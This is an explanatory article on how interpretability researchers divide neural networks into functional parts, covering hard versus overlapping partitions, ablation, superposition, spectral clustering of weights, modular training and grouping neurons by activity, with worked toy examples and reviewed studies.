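# Hard partitions and overlapping assignments in dividing neural networks into functional parts

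## What it means to divide a network into parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are good. Nobody decides which numbers will do what, so a trained network can translate French or write code without anyone knowing which part is responsible. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the trained network's internals.

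Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the work as breaking the network into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and then testing it. The first step constrains the others, and researchers have not agreed on how to do it. Some put every neuron into exactly one group. Others describe the network with a long list of features that can share neurons, and still others score each component by how much it contributes to some behaviour. These approaches often divide up different things, so they are not always rival answers to the same question.

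### What there is to divide

The smallest familiar piece is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed afterwards, while the activation depends on the input. Neurons come in layers, and each layer takes the output of earlier layers as its input.

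The activations of a layer of *d* neurons can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, for instance "neuron 1 up and neuron 2 down by the same amount". Each neuron has its own direction, the axis along which only its activation changes, but there are infinitely many others, and a network could use any of them to represent something. Interpretability researchers call such a representation a feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour related to that concept.

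Modern language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, and blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, work on each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the initial encoding of the tokens plus the sum of all earlier outputs. This additive structure is a large part of why people think they can divide these models into parts.

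### One table, three ways to fill it in

The result of any method for dividing a network can be written as a table. The rows are the units the method assigns to parts, such as neurons, attention heads, directions or pieces of a weight matrix, and the columns are the parts. Statisticians use the same kind of table to sort objects into clusters. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers, 2023), a review of that field, lists the questions to ask about any such table: whether membership is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, whether a unit can belong to two clusters, and whether every unit has to belong to one.

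Suppose a layer has four neurons and does two jobs, keeping track of whether a quotation is still open and recognising French. Neuron 3 takes part in both. (All the numbers here are invented.)

A hard partition puts each unit in exactly one part, so every row has a single 1:

| | Quotations | French |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 1 |

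An overlapping assignment lets a unit belong to several parts, so a row may have more than one non-zero entry:

| | Quotations | French |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 1 |

Soft attribution gives each unit a graded score for how much it contributes to each function:

| | Quotations | French |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
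| Neuron 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The hard partition had to assign neuron 3 to a single part, and it chose French because the neuron contributes more to French. Someone who saw only that table would think that neurons 1 and 2 handle quotations without neuron 3.

Keeping every score of 0.5 or more turns the graded table into the overlapping one. Raising the cutoff to 0.55 gives the hard partition, and at 0.65 neuron 2 drops out of both parts. So when a method starts from graded scores and ends with separate groups, some or all of the separation may come from the cutoff.

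Graded membership values can also be ambiguous. Van Mechelen and colleagues point out that a value of 0.7 can mean either that the unit belongs to the cluster to that degree, or that it belongs wholly to one cluster and the analyst is only 70% sure which. *Euclidean Distances, soft and spectral Clustering on Weighted Graphs* (2010) defines a soft partition as one in which no entry is negative and each row sums to 1. A hard partition is the special case with only zeros and ones. Attribution scores need not sum to 1, because a neuron's total contribution is not fixed. The scores for neuron 3 sum to 1.2 and those for neuron 2 to 0.7.

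Real layers also do many jobs besides the two in the column headings. With only two columns, a hard partition would have to call every neuron in the layer either a quotation neuron or a French neuron. A third column for everything else solves this problem. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, include one whenever they separate a pair of functions, because any layer holds information that belongs to neither. A column is only a list of members, so labeling it "French" is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

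### What the units are, and whether parts may share them

Dividing a network into parts involves choosing what the units are and whether parts may share them. Van Mechelen and colleagues treat these as separate questions, but people discussing neural networks easily confuse them and end up arguing about whether a network's parts overlap without saying what the parts consist of.

In the hard partition above, quotations and French have no neuron in common. If the units are whole layers instead, both functions are in the same row, because all four neurons belong to one layer. Changing the units can therefore make disjoint parts overlap without any change to the network.

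Conversely, two functions may both use every neuron in a layer while each depends on its own mixture of them. They overlap completely if the units are neurons but not at all if the units are directions. Saha and colleagues report cases of this in vision models, language models and small recurrent networks. They argue that "no neuron is specialised" and "the computation has no separate parts" are different claims, and that researchers have too often taken evidence for one as evidence for the other.

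*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into units. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The neurons involved could be scattered over several layers, so the fact would look spread out in a table of neurons or layers. They argue that it would still correspond to one vector of weights, and so to one row in a table of such vectors.

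The architecture already divides a network into neurons, attention heads and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues find problems with using any of these as the functional parts. Single neurons and single attention heads respond to several kinds of thing, and experiments that edit individual layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit. Braun and colleagues concede that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate, but object that it would be needlessly long and that its parts would have no single meaning. Researchers therefore can't choose units by accuracy alone and need another standard, such as brevity or the results of an experiment.

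### Removing a part to see what changes

The usual experiment is ablation, which means removing a unit or a part to see what changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes two common versions. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, and mean ablation replaces them with their average over the training data. According to the survey, zeroing can cause disruptions that never occur when the model runs normally. Some of the damage then comes from those disruptions rather than from the loss of the part.

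The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation may matter less in practice than it seems. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the accuracy drops from the two types of ablation were closely correlated (0.90 to 0.97) across components of language models. The method for choosing which components to remove made far more difference. With one method, the average necessity score was 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation; with another, it was 0.11 and 0.14.

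Ablation can test whether a part is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A part is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else in the tested region is removed. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tested sufficiency by setting every component to zero except a chosen subset and checking whether the model still produced the behaviour.

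Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If two neurons each carry a complete copy of some fact, either is sufficient, so neither is necessary. When a behaviour takes two neurons working together, both are necessary but neither is sufficient alone. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the connections that four language models use for the concept of animacy. The sets of connections sufficient for the task were often large and spread out. Yet disabling only the 20 top-ranked connections pushed faithfulness, a measure of how well the model's original behaviour survives, below 0.1 in all four models. A researcher who tested only for necessity might have concluded that the models use just those 20 connections for animacy.

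A related technique, activation patching, swaps in activations from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a small example with an attention head, a neuron and the input words "Nobel" and "Peace". Corrupting any one of these in a normal run breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. In a corrupted run, restoring just one of them brings the behaviour back only if it is the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda call the neuron sufficient to restore the behaviour. This is weaker than sufficiency in the sense above, because the experimenter supplies the neuron's correct output, so the components that normally produce it don't have to work.

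All such results depend on the prompts and the kind of removal that the researchers tried. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about circuits, the sets of connected components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Ablating a circuit shows that this particular ablation changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only source of the behaviour.

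The four-neuron layer shows how sharing affects these tests. If contributions simply add up, which in real networks they often don't, ablating the French part of the hard partition (neurons 3 and 4) lowers the total French score by 94%, but it also lowers the quotation score by 25%. Ablating neurons 1 and 2 lowers the quotation score by 75% and the French score by 6%. The ideal result is a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only function A and removing part B harms only function B. Neuron 3 prevents this because it serves both functions. The overlapping table describes the layer more accurately but does not help with removal. Its quotation part includes neuron 3, so ablating that part removes all of the quotation score and half of the French score.

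### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neuron 3 is a toy version of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. Researchers find such neurons all the time. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reproduces a well-known example from an image model, a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. In a language model, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one neuron may fire for city names, date formats and programming code. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it fires for several concepts and changing its activation also changes behaviour connected with each of them. That seems right, since a neuron can fire for something without affecting the rest of the network.

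The most popular explanation is superposition, which researchers mostly know from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The idea is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) adds the counting argument that, with far more features than neurons, no scheme can give every feature its own neuron.

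It isn't obvious that a network could get away with this. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. The network stores the difference:

*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

We can read the features back by setting *f*₁ to *h* when *h* is positive and *f*₂ to −*h* when *h* is negative, and each to zero otherwise. This is exactly right if at most one feature is present. If both are present, which happens with probability *p*², they cancel, *h* is 0, and the readout misses both. The expected squared error over the two features is therefore 2*p*². A network that stored only *f*₁ and always output 0 for *f*₂ would have an expected error of *p*. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below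 one half, and much better for rare features. At *p* = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Superposition causes little interference when few features are present at once, and representing more features than there are neurons makes some neurons polysemantic. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features and two neurons, with one feature on each neuron. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees puts the features along (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, so each neuron responds to both features and is polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the two directions remain at right angles (their inner product is (−1 +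 1)/2 = 0). Reading one feature picks up nothing of the other, and rotating back returns each feature to its own neuron with no loss.

How often this happens in real networks probably depends on the part of the network. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which creates some pressure during training for features to align with neurons. The axes of the residual stream have no such special role, so one should expect mixed coordinates there with or without superposition. Even in MLP blocks, the inference is shaky. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

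Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They note that dictionary-learning methods such as sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a list of feature directions, can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of these methods doesn't show that superposition occurs. Elhage and colleagues argued for superposition in real models on the grounds that their toy networks' predictions matched the polysemantic neurons researchers had already seen. That match is decent evidence, but other explanations also predict polysemantic neurons.

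If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, a hard partition exists, and researchers will find it once they switch from neurons to the right directions. If there are more features than dimensions, no choice of axes can give every feature its own axis, so in a table with a row for each axis and a column for each feature, some features must share a row.

### Why the choice matters for safety

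AI developers would like to be able to say what their models cannot do. As Barez and colleagues observe, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and a model that fails to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen on a thousand prompts may succeed on the next one. If researchers could show that a dangerous capability is located in only one part of the network, the developer could delete that part before release and tell a regulator that the remaining network can't do the dangerous thing. But what counts as a part depends on how somebody divided the network, so the assurance depends on that division too.

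## Grouping neurons by the weights that connect them

The most direct way to get a hard partition is to group neurons using only the weights between them. A large weight between two neurons means that one strongly influences the other, so they may serve the same function. A researcher can then look for groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them, without running the network on any inputs. Several teams have tried this since 2020. They first found that ordinary trained networks are only slightly divided into such groups, and later work has mostly tried to train networks that are more clearly divided.

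### From network to graph

A mathematical graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) make every neuron a vertex and draw edges between neurons in adjacent layers. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight connecting the two neurons, so −3 counts as much as 3, and the graph does not record whether one neuron excites or suppresses the other. The graph also leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums before applying the nonlinear function. This omission matters because a bias can keep a neuron at zero on every input, however large its weights are.

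The adjacency matrix *A* lists all the edges, with a zero where two neurons have no connection. Here is the matrix for a small invented network in which neurons a1 and a2 feed b1 and b2:

| | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| b1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron's degree is the sum of its row, which is 4 for all of these. The volume of a group, vol(*X*), is the sum of its members' degrees, and *W*(*X*, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave the group. The usual score for a division into groups *X*₁, ..., *X*ₖ is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

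n-cut = ½ Σ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

A lower n-cut means a better grouping. Grouping {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} cuts the two edges of weight 1. Each group has volume 8, so the n-cut is ½(2/8 + 2/8) = 0.25. The other pairing, {a1, b2} and {a2, b1}, cuts the two edges of weight 3 and has an n-cut of ½(6/8 + 6/8) = 0.75.

*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that the formula includes the volumes because minimising the cut weight alone often just separates one vertex from all the others. The ½ stops every edge from counting twice. Filan and colleagues leave it out, so their scores are twice as large. They also interpret the scores as probabilities. If we pick a group at random and then pick one of the connections attached to its neurons, with heavier connections more likely, the probability that this connection leads out of the group is their n-cut divided by the number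 of groups. For two groups, that equals the formula above, so in the better division a quarter of the connection weight leaves its group.

### How spectral clustering finds the groups

With four neurons, one can simply try every division. With a thousand this is hopeless, and finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It drops the requirement that a neuron be either in a group or out of it, gives each neuron a real number instead, and looks for numbers that differ as little as possible across heavy edges. Only at the end does it turn the numbers back into groups. The steps are:

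1. Build the adjacency matrix *A* and the diagonal matrix *D* of degrees.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*A*, where *I* is the identity matrix.
3. Find the *k* eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues, where *k* is the number of groups wanted. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each eigenvector holds one number per neuron.
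4. Treat each neuron's *k* numbers as coordinates and run k-means, a procedure that assigns every point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

In the four-neuron example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The first eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), doesn't distinguish the neurons. The second, in the order a1, a2, b1, b2, is (1, −1, 1, −1). This puts a1 and b1 at one point and a2 and b2 at another, so k-means can easily separate the two pairs.

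Spectral clustering can give poor results on larger graphs, and Von Luxburg stresses that there is no guarantee on how close it comes to the best division. One known failure is on a ladder-shaped graph with some of its rungs missing. The best division cuts across the ladder, through two edges, but unnormalised spectral clustering always cuts it lengthwise through the remaining rungs, and the result gets worse as the ladder gets longer. Since researchers report the n-cut of whatever division the algorithm returned, a bad score may mean that the network has no good division or that the algorithm failed to find it.

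### What the score takes for granted

If we add a neuron s to the example, with a connection of weight 2 to each of b1 and b2, it belongs equally to both groups, but a hard partition has to put it in one. If s joins a1 and b1, the groups have volumes 14 and 10 and the cut weight is 4, so the n-cut is ½(4/14 + 4/10), or about 0.34. By symmetry, putting s with a2 and b2 gives the same n-cut.

A researcher can't tell from that score that s is shared. A network without s would score exactly the same if its strong weights were 23 and its weak ones 12. From a score of 0.34, a researcher could conclude that the two groups are a bit less separate than before, but not that one neuron is responsible for the change.

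Partway through, the algorithm does have the information that s is shared. The second eigenvector of the five-neuron graph is roughly (1, −1, 0.82, −0.82, 0), where the last entry is for s, so s sits exactly midway between the groups. K-means then has to assign s to one group, and it will leave s in whichever group it started in. The method assumes that no neuron is shared only at this last step, when it rounds graded numbers to a yes or a no.

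A second assumption is that large weights mean shared function. But Filan and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights into a hidden neuron by any positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number without changing the function the network computes. Suppose that b1 and b2 feed s. Doubling the weights into b1 (and its bias, if it has one) and halving its weight to s leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but breaks the tie. Putting s with a1 and b1 now scores 0.36, while putting it with a2 and b2 scores 0.27. So the grouping depends partly on a choice of scale that has no effect on what the network does. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have low n-cuts, they rescaled the weights into every hidden neuron to a standard size after each step, because otherwise training could have improved the score by rescaling alone.

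Spectral clustering also requires the number of groups, *k*, to be chosen in advance, and the eigenvalues can help with this choice. Von Luxburg proves that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph, so a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump suggest an equal number of nearly separate groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) infers the number of modules from the largest such jump. For its networks with four inputs, a fully modular solution should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1.

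In the four-neuron example, the largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, which correctly suggests two groups. Adding the shared neuron s changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.59, 1, 1.41 and 2, and the gap after the second is no longer the largest. A single shared neuron can therefore make the estimate wrong, at least in a network this small.

### Ordinary trained networks are only slightly clusterable

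*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) introduced a measure of modularity based on graph clustering and applied it to multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of fully connected layers) trained on small images. In a larger study a year later, Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups and compared its n-cut with those of 50 networks made by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer. This comparison is necessary because any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance.

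The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Some networks were then pruned through further training that gradually set 90% of their weights to zero, and some were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons. The study also includes convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image. For these, each vertex is a channel, the output of one filter across the whole image. The VGG networks in the table are larger CNNs that learned to classify small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table converts the scores into the average share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups. A random division into 12 equal groups would give about 92%.

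| Network and training | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruned, dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, digits, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 67.8% | 30.0% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, dropout | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 |

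For the MLPs, the effect is very consistent but fairly small. Every network in those three rows was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, yet even in the most clusterable kind, about 70% of the connection weight leaves its own group. The same is true of six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, but for one, Inception-V3, the figure was 24.2%, against 24.5% for the shuffled versions. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low absolute figure to its already modular architecture.

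The fifth row looks odd because shuffling made those networks far more clusterable than training did. Shuffling probably leaves a few small groups of neurons almost cut off from the rest, which gives a very low n-cut without a useful division. Filan and colleagues saw this in some MLPs they had trained with a penalty on large weights. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, reasoning that a value near zero did not reflect the bulk of the network.

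With 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly all the pruned MLPs beat all 320 shuffles, but with two groups, none of the 40 did. A likely reason is that the best way to split a layered network in two is to separate the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the total weight crossing that split, so the trained network has no advantage over the shuffled ones.

Clusters seemed to come from learning rather than from the training procedure itself. Networks trained on random images with random labels, too many to memorise, never became more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When Filan and colleagues cut the dataset to 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it and were more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

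It is much less clear whether the clusters correspond to separate jobs. In one experiment, each image contained two digits side by side. For some networks the digits always matched, and for others they were independent and the network had to output the last digit of their sum. The second task gives a network a reason to process the halves separately, and networks trained on it were more clusterable, relative to copies with shuffled weights, than the others were. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues mixed digit images with pictures of vertical lines. They expected that a network with separate regions for the two kinds of input would be more clusterable than a network trained on either kind alone, but the n-cuts fell between those of networks trained on each kind.

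### Do the clusters do anything?

N-cut measures only how neurons are connected, so the clusters' functions have to be tested separately. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested them in image classifiers ranging from small MLPs to ImageNet models. They divided the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet models into 32, then split each cluster by layer. They compared each resulting set of neurons with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Matching size and layer makes the random sets a good control, because removing more neurons, or neurons from a more sensitive layer, does more damage whatever the neurons' function.

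They tested whether the clusters were important and coherent. A cluster is important if ablating it lowers the network's accuracy more than ablating random neurons does. It is coherent if its neurons respond to the same kind of thing.

An unusually large number of clusters were important. Hod and colleagues summarise the rankings with a statistic that would be 0.98 if clusters were no different from random sets. For clusters based on the weights of the whole network, it was 2.13 for the MLPs, 1.50 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 2.54 for VGG-16, an ImageNet model. However, this statistic is most sensitive to clusters near the top of the ranking and reveals little about the average cluster. In VGG-16, the average effect of a cluster corresponded to about one and a half times the damage of a random set. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it corresponded to only about half, because the method had picked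 out a few crucial groups along with many that hardly mattered.

As one test of the clusters' coherence, Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite each weight-based cluster as strongly as possible, and did the same for random sets of neurons. In two ImageNet networks, the clusters responded roughly 9 to 22% more strongly to their images than the random sets did to theirs. In the smaller networks, the average advantage was tiny, absent or negative.

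The results for classes were worse. If one cluster handled cats and another handled trucks, ablating the first should mostly hurt accuracy on cats, so the damage should vary a lot between classes. Hod and colleagues report this test for five kinds of network, and in all five the damage varied less, on average, than it did for random neurons, whether they had grouped the neurons by weights or by activity. This is close to the opposite of a double dissociation between classes. The clusters could still divide the work in some other way, such as by texture or shape, and the generated images are weak evidence of this. But the tests can't be used to identify what any cluster does or how clusters relate to each other, and Hod and colleagues recommend them only for finding groups worth a closer look.

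### Training networks to come apart

Filan and colleagues tried to make MLPs divide more neatly by changing their initial weights. Before training, they randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, then multiplied the weights between neurons in different groups by 0.6 and those between neurons in the same group by 4.6. In networks trained on digits and then pruned, this reduced the share of connection weight running between groups from 74% to 48%, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect on CNNs. The researchers chose the groups at random, before the network had learned any functions that could be divided among them.

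In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) first measured how well ordinary networks divide into clusters. Their score, *C*, is the share of a layer's squared weight that stays inside clusters. With two clusters, chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Spectral clustering of a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.6, and they report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model. This weak separation fits the small margins that Filan and colleagues found.

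They then added *C* to the training objective, so that training rewarded a network both for correct answers and for keeping its weights inside clusters. The clusters were arbitrary blocks of equal size. Starting from clusters found by an algorithm had given only a slight advantage, which vanished during training. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division) perfectly with every component completely separated.

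This shows that training can separate the weights, but the resulting clusters did not reliably take on separate functions. An early draft of the paper reported that the clusters of a CIFAR-10 network specialised on different classes. The later version concludes that the clusters "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". When Golechha and colleagues trained the language model Gemma this way on chemistry questions from several categories, the clusters did not specialise and the model performed worse. In a version of GPT-2 with four clusters in a layer, leaving only one switched on produced wrong predictions for about 80% of the samples, many more than in the ordinary model. One reason may be that the training separated only some of the weight matrices. Information can still mix in the attention heads and the residual stream, so clusters with no direct connections may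 still depend on each other. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that they may have worked at the wrong level of granularity.

One clear benefit of training for separation was that recognising each class took fewer parameters. Automated pruning isolated the part of a CIFAR-10 network needed for each class, and these parts had on average 61.25% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the separated one. The connections between clusters made up less than 0.4% of all parameters, so losing them can't explain the difference. Training for separation seems to have reorganised the computation to be smaller, though not into one job per cluster.

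Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, obtained modules with recognisable functions in much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, to train agents that move around a small grid. One task was to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles.

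Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position on an imaginary sheet and penalised connections according to their length as well as their strength. The penalty on a weight *w* between neurons at distance *d* was proportional to log((*d* − 0.95)|*w*| + 1). Neurons directly opposite each other in adjacent layers are at distance 1, so the penalty on a connection between them is very small. During training, the algorithm also swapped the positions of heavily connected neurons within a layer whenever this lowered the total penalty. The researchers then pruned the weakest connections. Unlike the experiments with tags and blocks, this method did not specify which neurons belonged together.

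To find the groups, they started with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in social and other networks. Some researchers apply its successor, Leiden, to attribution scores. Louvain looks for a division in which the weight inside communities exceeds what would be expected if the same neurons were connected at random. It also determines the number of communities, so *k* need not be known. But according to *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, methods that maximise this excess weight overfit, treating noise as structure, and also miss real communities when there are many. In an artificial network with 30 communities, such a method found only 18.

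Louvain also suits neural networks poorly because it compares them with a random network in which any two neurons can connect, while real connections run only between adjacent layers. Soligo and colleagues found that it split modules into pieces that did not span the network's depth. Input neurons caused problems too, because they often connect to many others. The researchers' extended version therefore sets the input neurons aside, groups the rest, and then assigns each input to the community it connects to most strongly. Finally, it merges neighbouring communities as long as this makes them more isolated and brings them closer to a second grouping, based on which neurons are active together.

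These modules matched directions of movement. Disabling one module by setting all its parameters to −50 reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional version of the obstacle task. In another task, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. This is the best evidence so far that groups found largely from weights can have separate functions, although the test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the modules include the output neurons for their own moves, and large negative weights into an output neuron tend to suppress that move whatever the rest of the module computes. More convincingly, disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not raise the proportion of moves that ended in failure, so the remaining modules apparently still made sensible decisions.

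By the point where modules emerged, the separation had lowered average reward by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the third, where the agent must reach the correct one of two keys. The networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters than ordinary ones, which makes any division easier to see. Nobody has shown that the method works on a large language model.

The key task also contains a real version of neuron s, an input that indicates which key is the target. Both the left-right module and the up-down module need this input. It stayed connected to both however strongly Soligo and colleagues penalised connections, because the agent can't solve the task without this information. But their algorithm assigns each input to only one community, so the final partition puts this one in whichever module has the larger weights to it.

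## Grouping neurons by how they behave

Researchers can also run the network on many inputs and group the neurons that behave alike. This solves one problem with weight-based groups. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change a grouping based on n-cut, but it doesn't affect how closely the neuron's activity correlates with that of other neurons. But the groups depend on which inputs the researchers choose and on what counts as behaving alike.

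### The same inputs or the same effects

Two neurons can be alike because they respond to the same inputs (upstream similarity) or because they have the same effect on the output (downstream similarity). Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether both kinds of similarity lead to the same groups. They used two measures of each kind:

| Measure | Kind | What makes neurons *i* and *j* similar | Quantity averaged over inputs |
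|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | Their activations rise and fall together | (*h*ᵢ − mean)(*h*ⱼ − mean) |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | The same small changes to the input affect both | ∂*h*ᵢ/∂*x* · ∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x* |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Small changes to either one move the outputs the same way | ∂*y*/∂*h*ᵢ · ∂*y*/∂*h*ⱼ |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | The effect of one on the loss depends on the other | ∂²*L*/∂*h*ᵢ∂*h*ⱼ |

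*x* is the input, *h* is a neuron's activation, *y* is the last layer's outputs, and *L* is the loss (the error that training reduces). None of the four measures depends on the sign of the average.

The two kinds can divide the same network in completely different ways. Suppose a small network receives two unrelated numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs their sum and their difference. Neurons n1 and n2 both copy *x*₁, and n3 and n4 both copy *x*₂. The first output is n1 + n3 and the second is n2 − n4. Both upstream measures give the groups {n1, n2} and {n3, n4}. Output sensitivity gives {n1, n3} and {n2, n4}, and so does the Hessian if the loss is the squared error. Each division is perfect by its own measure, with no similarity between groups, but any two neurons grouped together in one division are separated in the other.

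Both divisions also pass an ablation test, but for different functions. Ablating n1 and n3 destroys the sum and leaves the difference intact. Ablating n1 and n2 damages both outputs, but removes all of the network's information about *x*₁ and none about *x*₂. Someone therefore needs the downstream groups to stop a model from producing something, and the upstream groups to stop it from using some information.

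Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 small networks to classify handwritten digits and grouped the neurons in each layer by each measure, using the kind of score that the Louvain algorithm maximises. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but there was "little agreement" between upstream and downstream groups, including in wider and deeper networks. They found the same split when they scored the groups from one measure on the similarities from another, so the disagreement wasn't just because each measure allowed many equally good groupings.

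Training only slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream groups. The two downstream measures already agreed in untrained networks, probably because they are mathematically similar (in the example above they are identical). The upstream measures agreed only after training. Recognising digits may not have separate sub-tasks for a network to divide up, and Lange and colleagues think the two kinds of group may match better in larger models with more structured tasks. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a large language model.

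They also found that dropout made groups much more distinct, because it turned neurons within a group into near-copies of one another. That may be why Filan and colleagues found networks trained with dropout more clusterable. Near-copies score well as a group even though they are redundant, rather than each doing a different part of a job.

### Dividing neurons and prompts at the same time

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied an upstream method to three versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Earlier studies had mostly chosen the topics in advance and looked for the neurons that respond to each, which gave heavily overlapping sets. Yu and colleagues wanted to discover the topics along with the neurons and required the sets to be disjoint.

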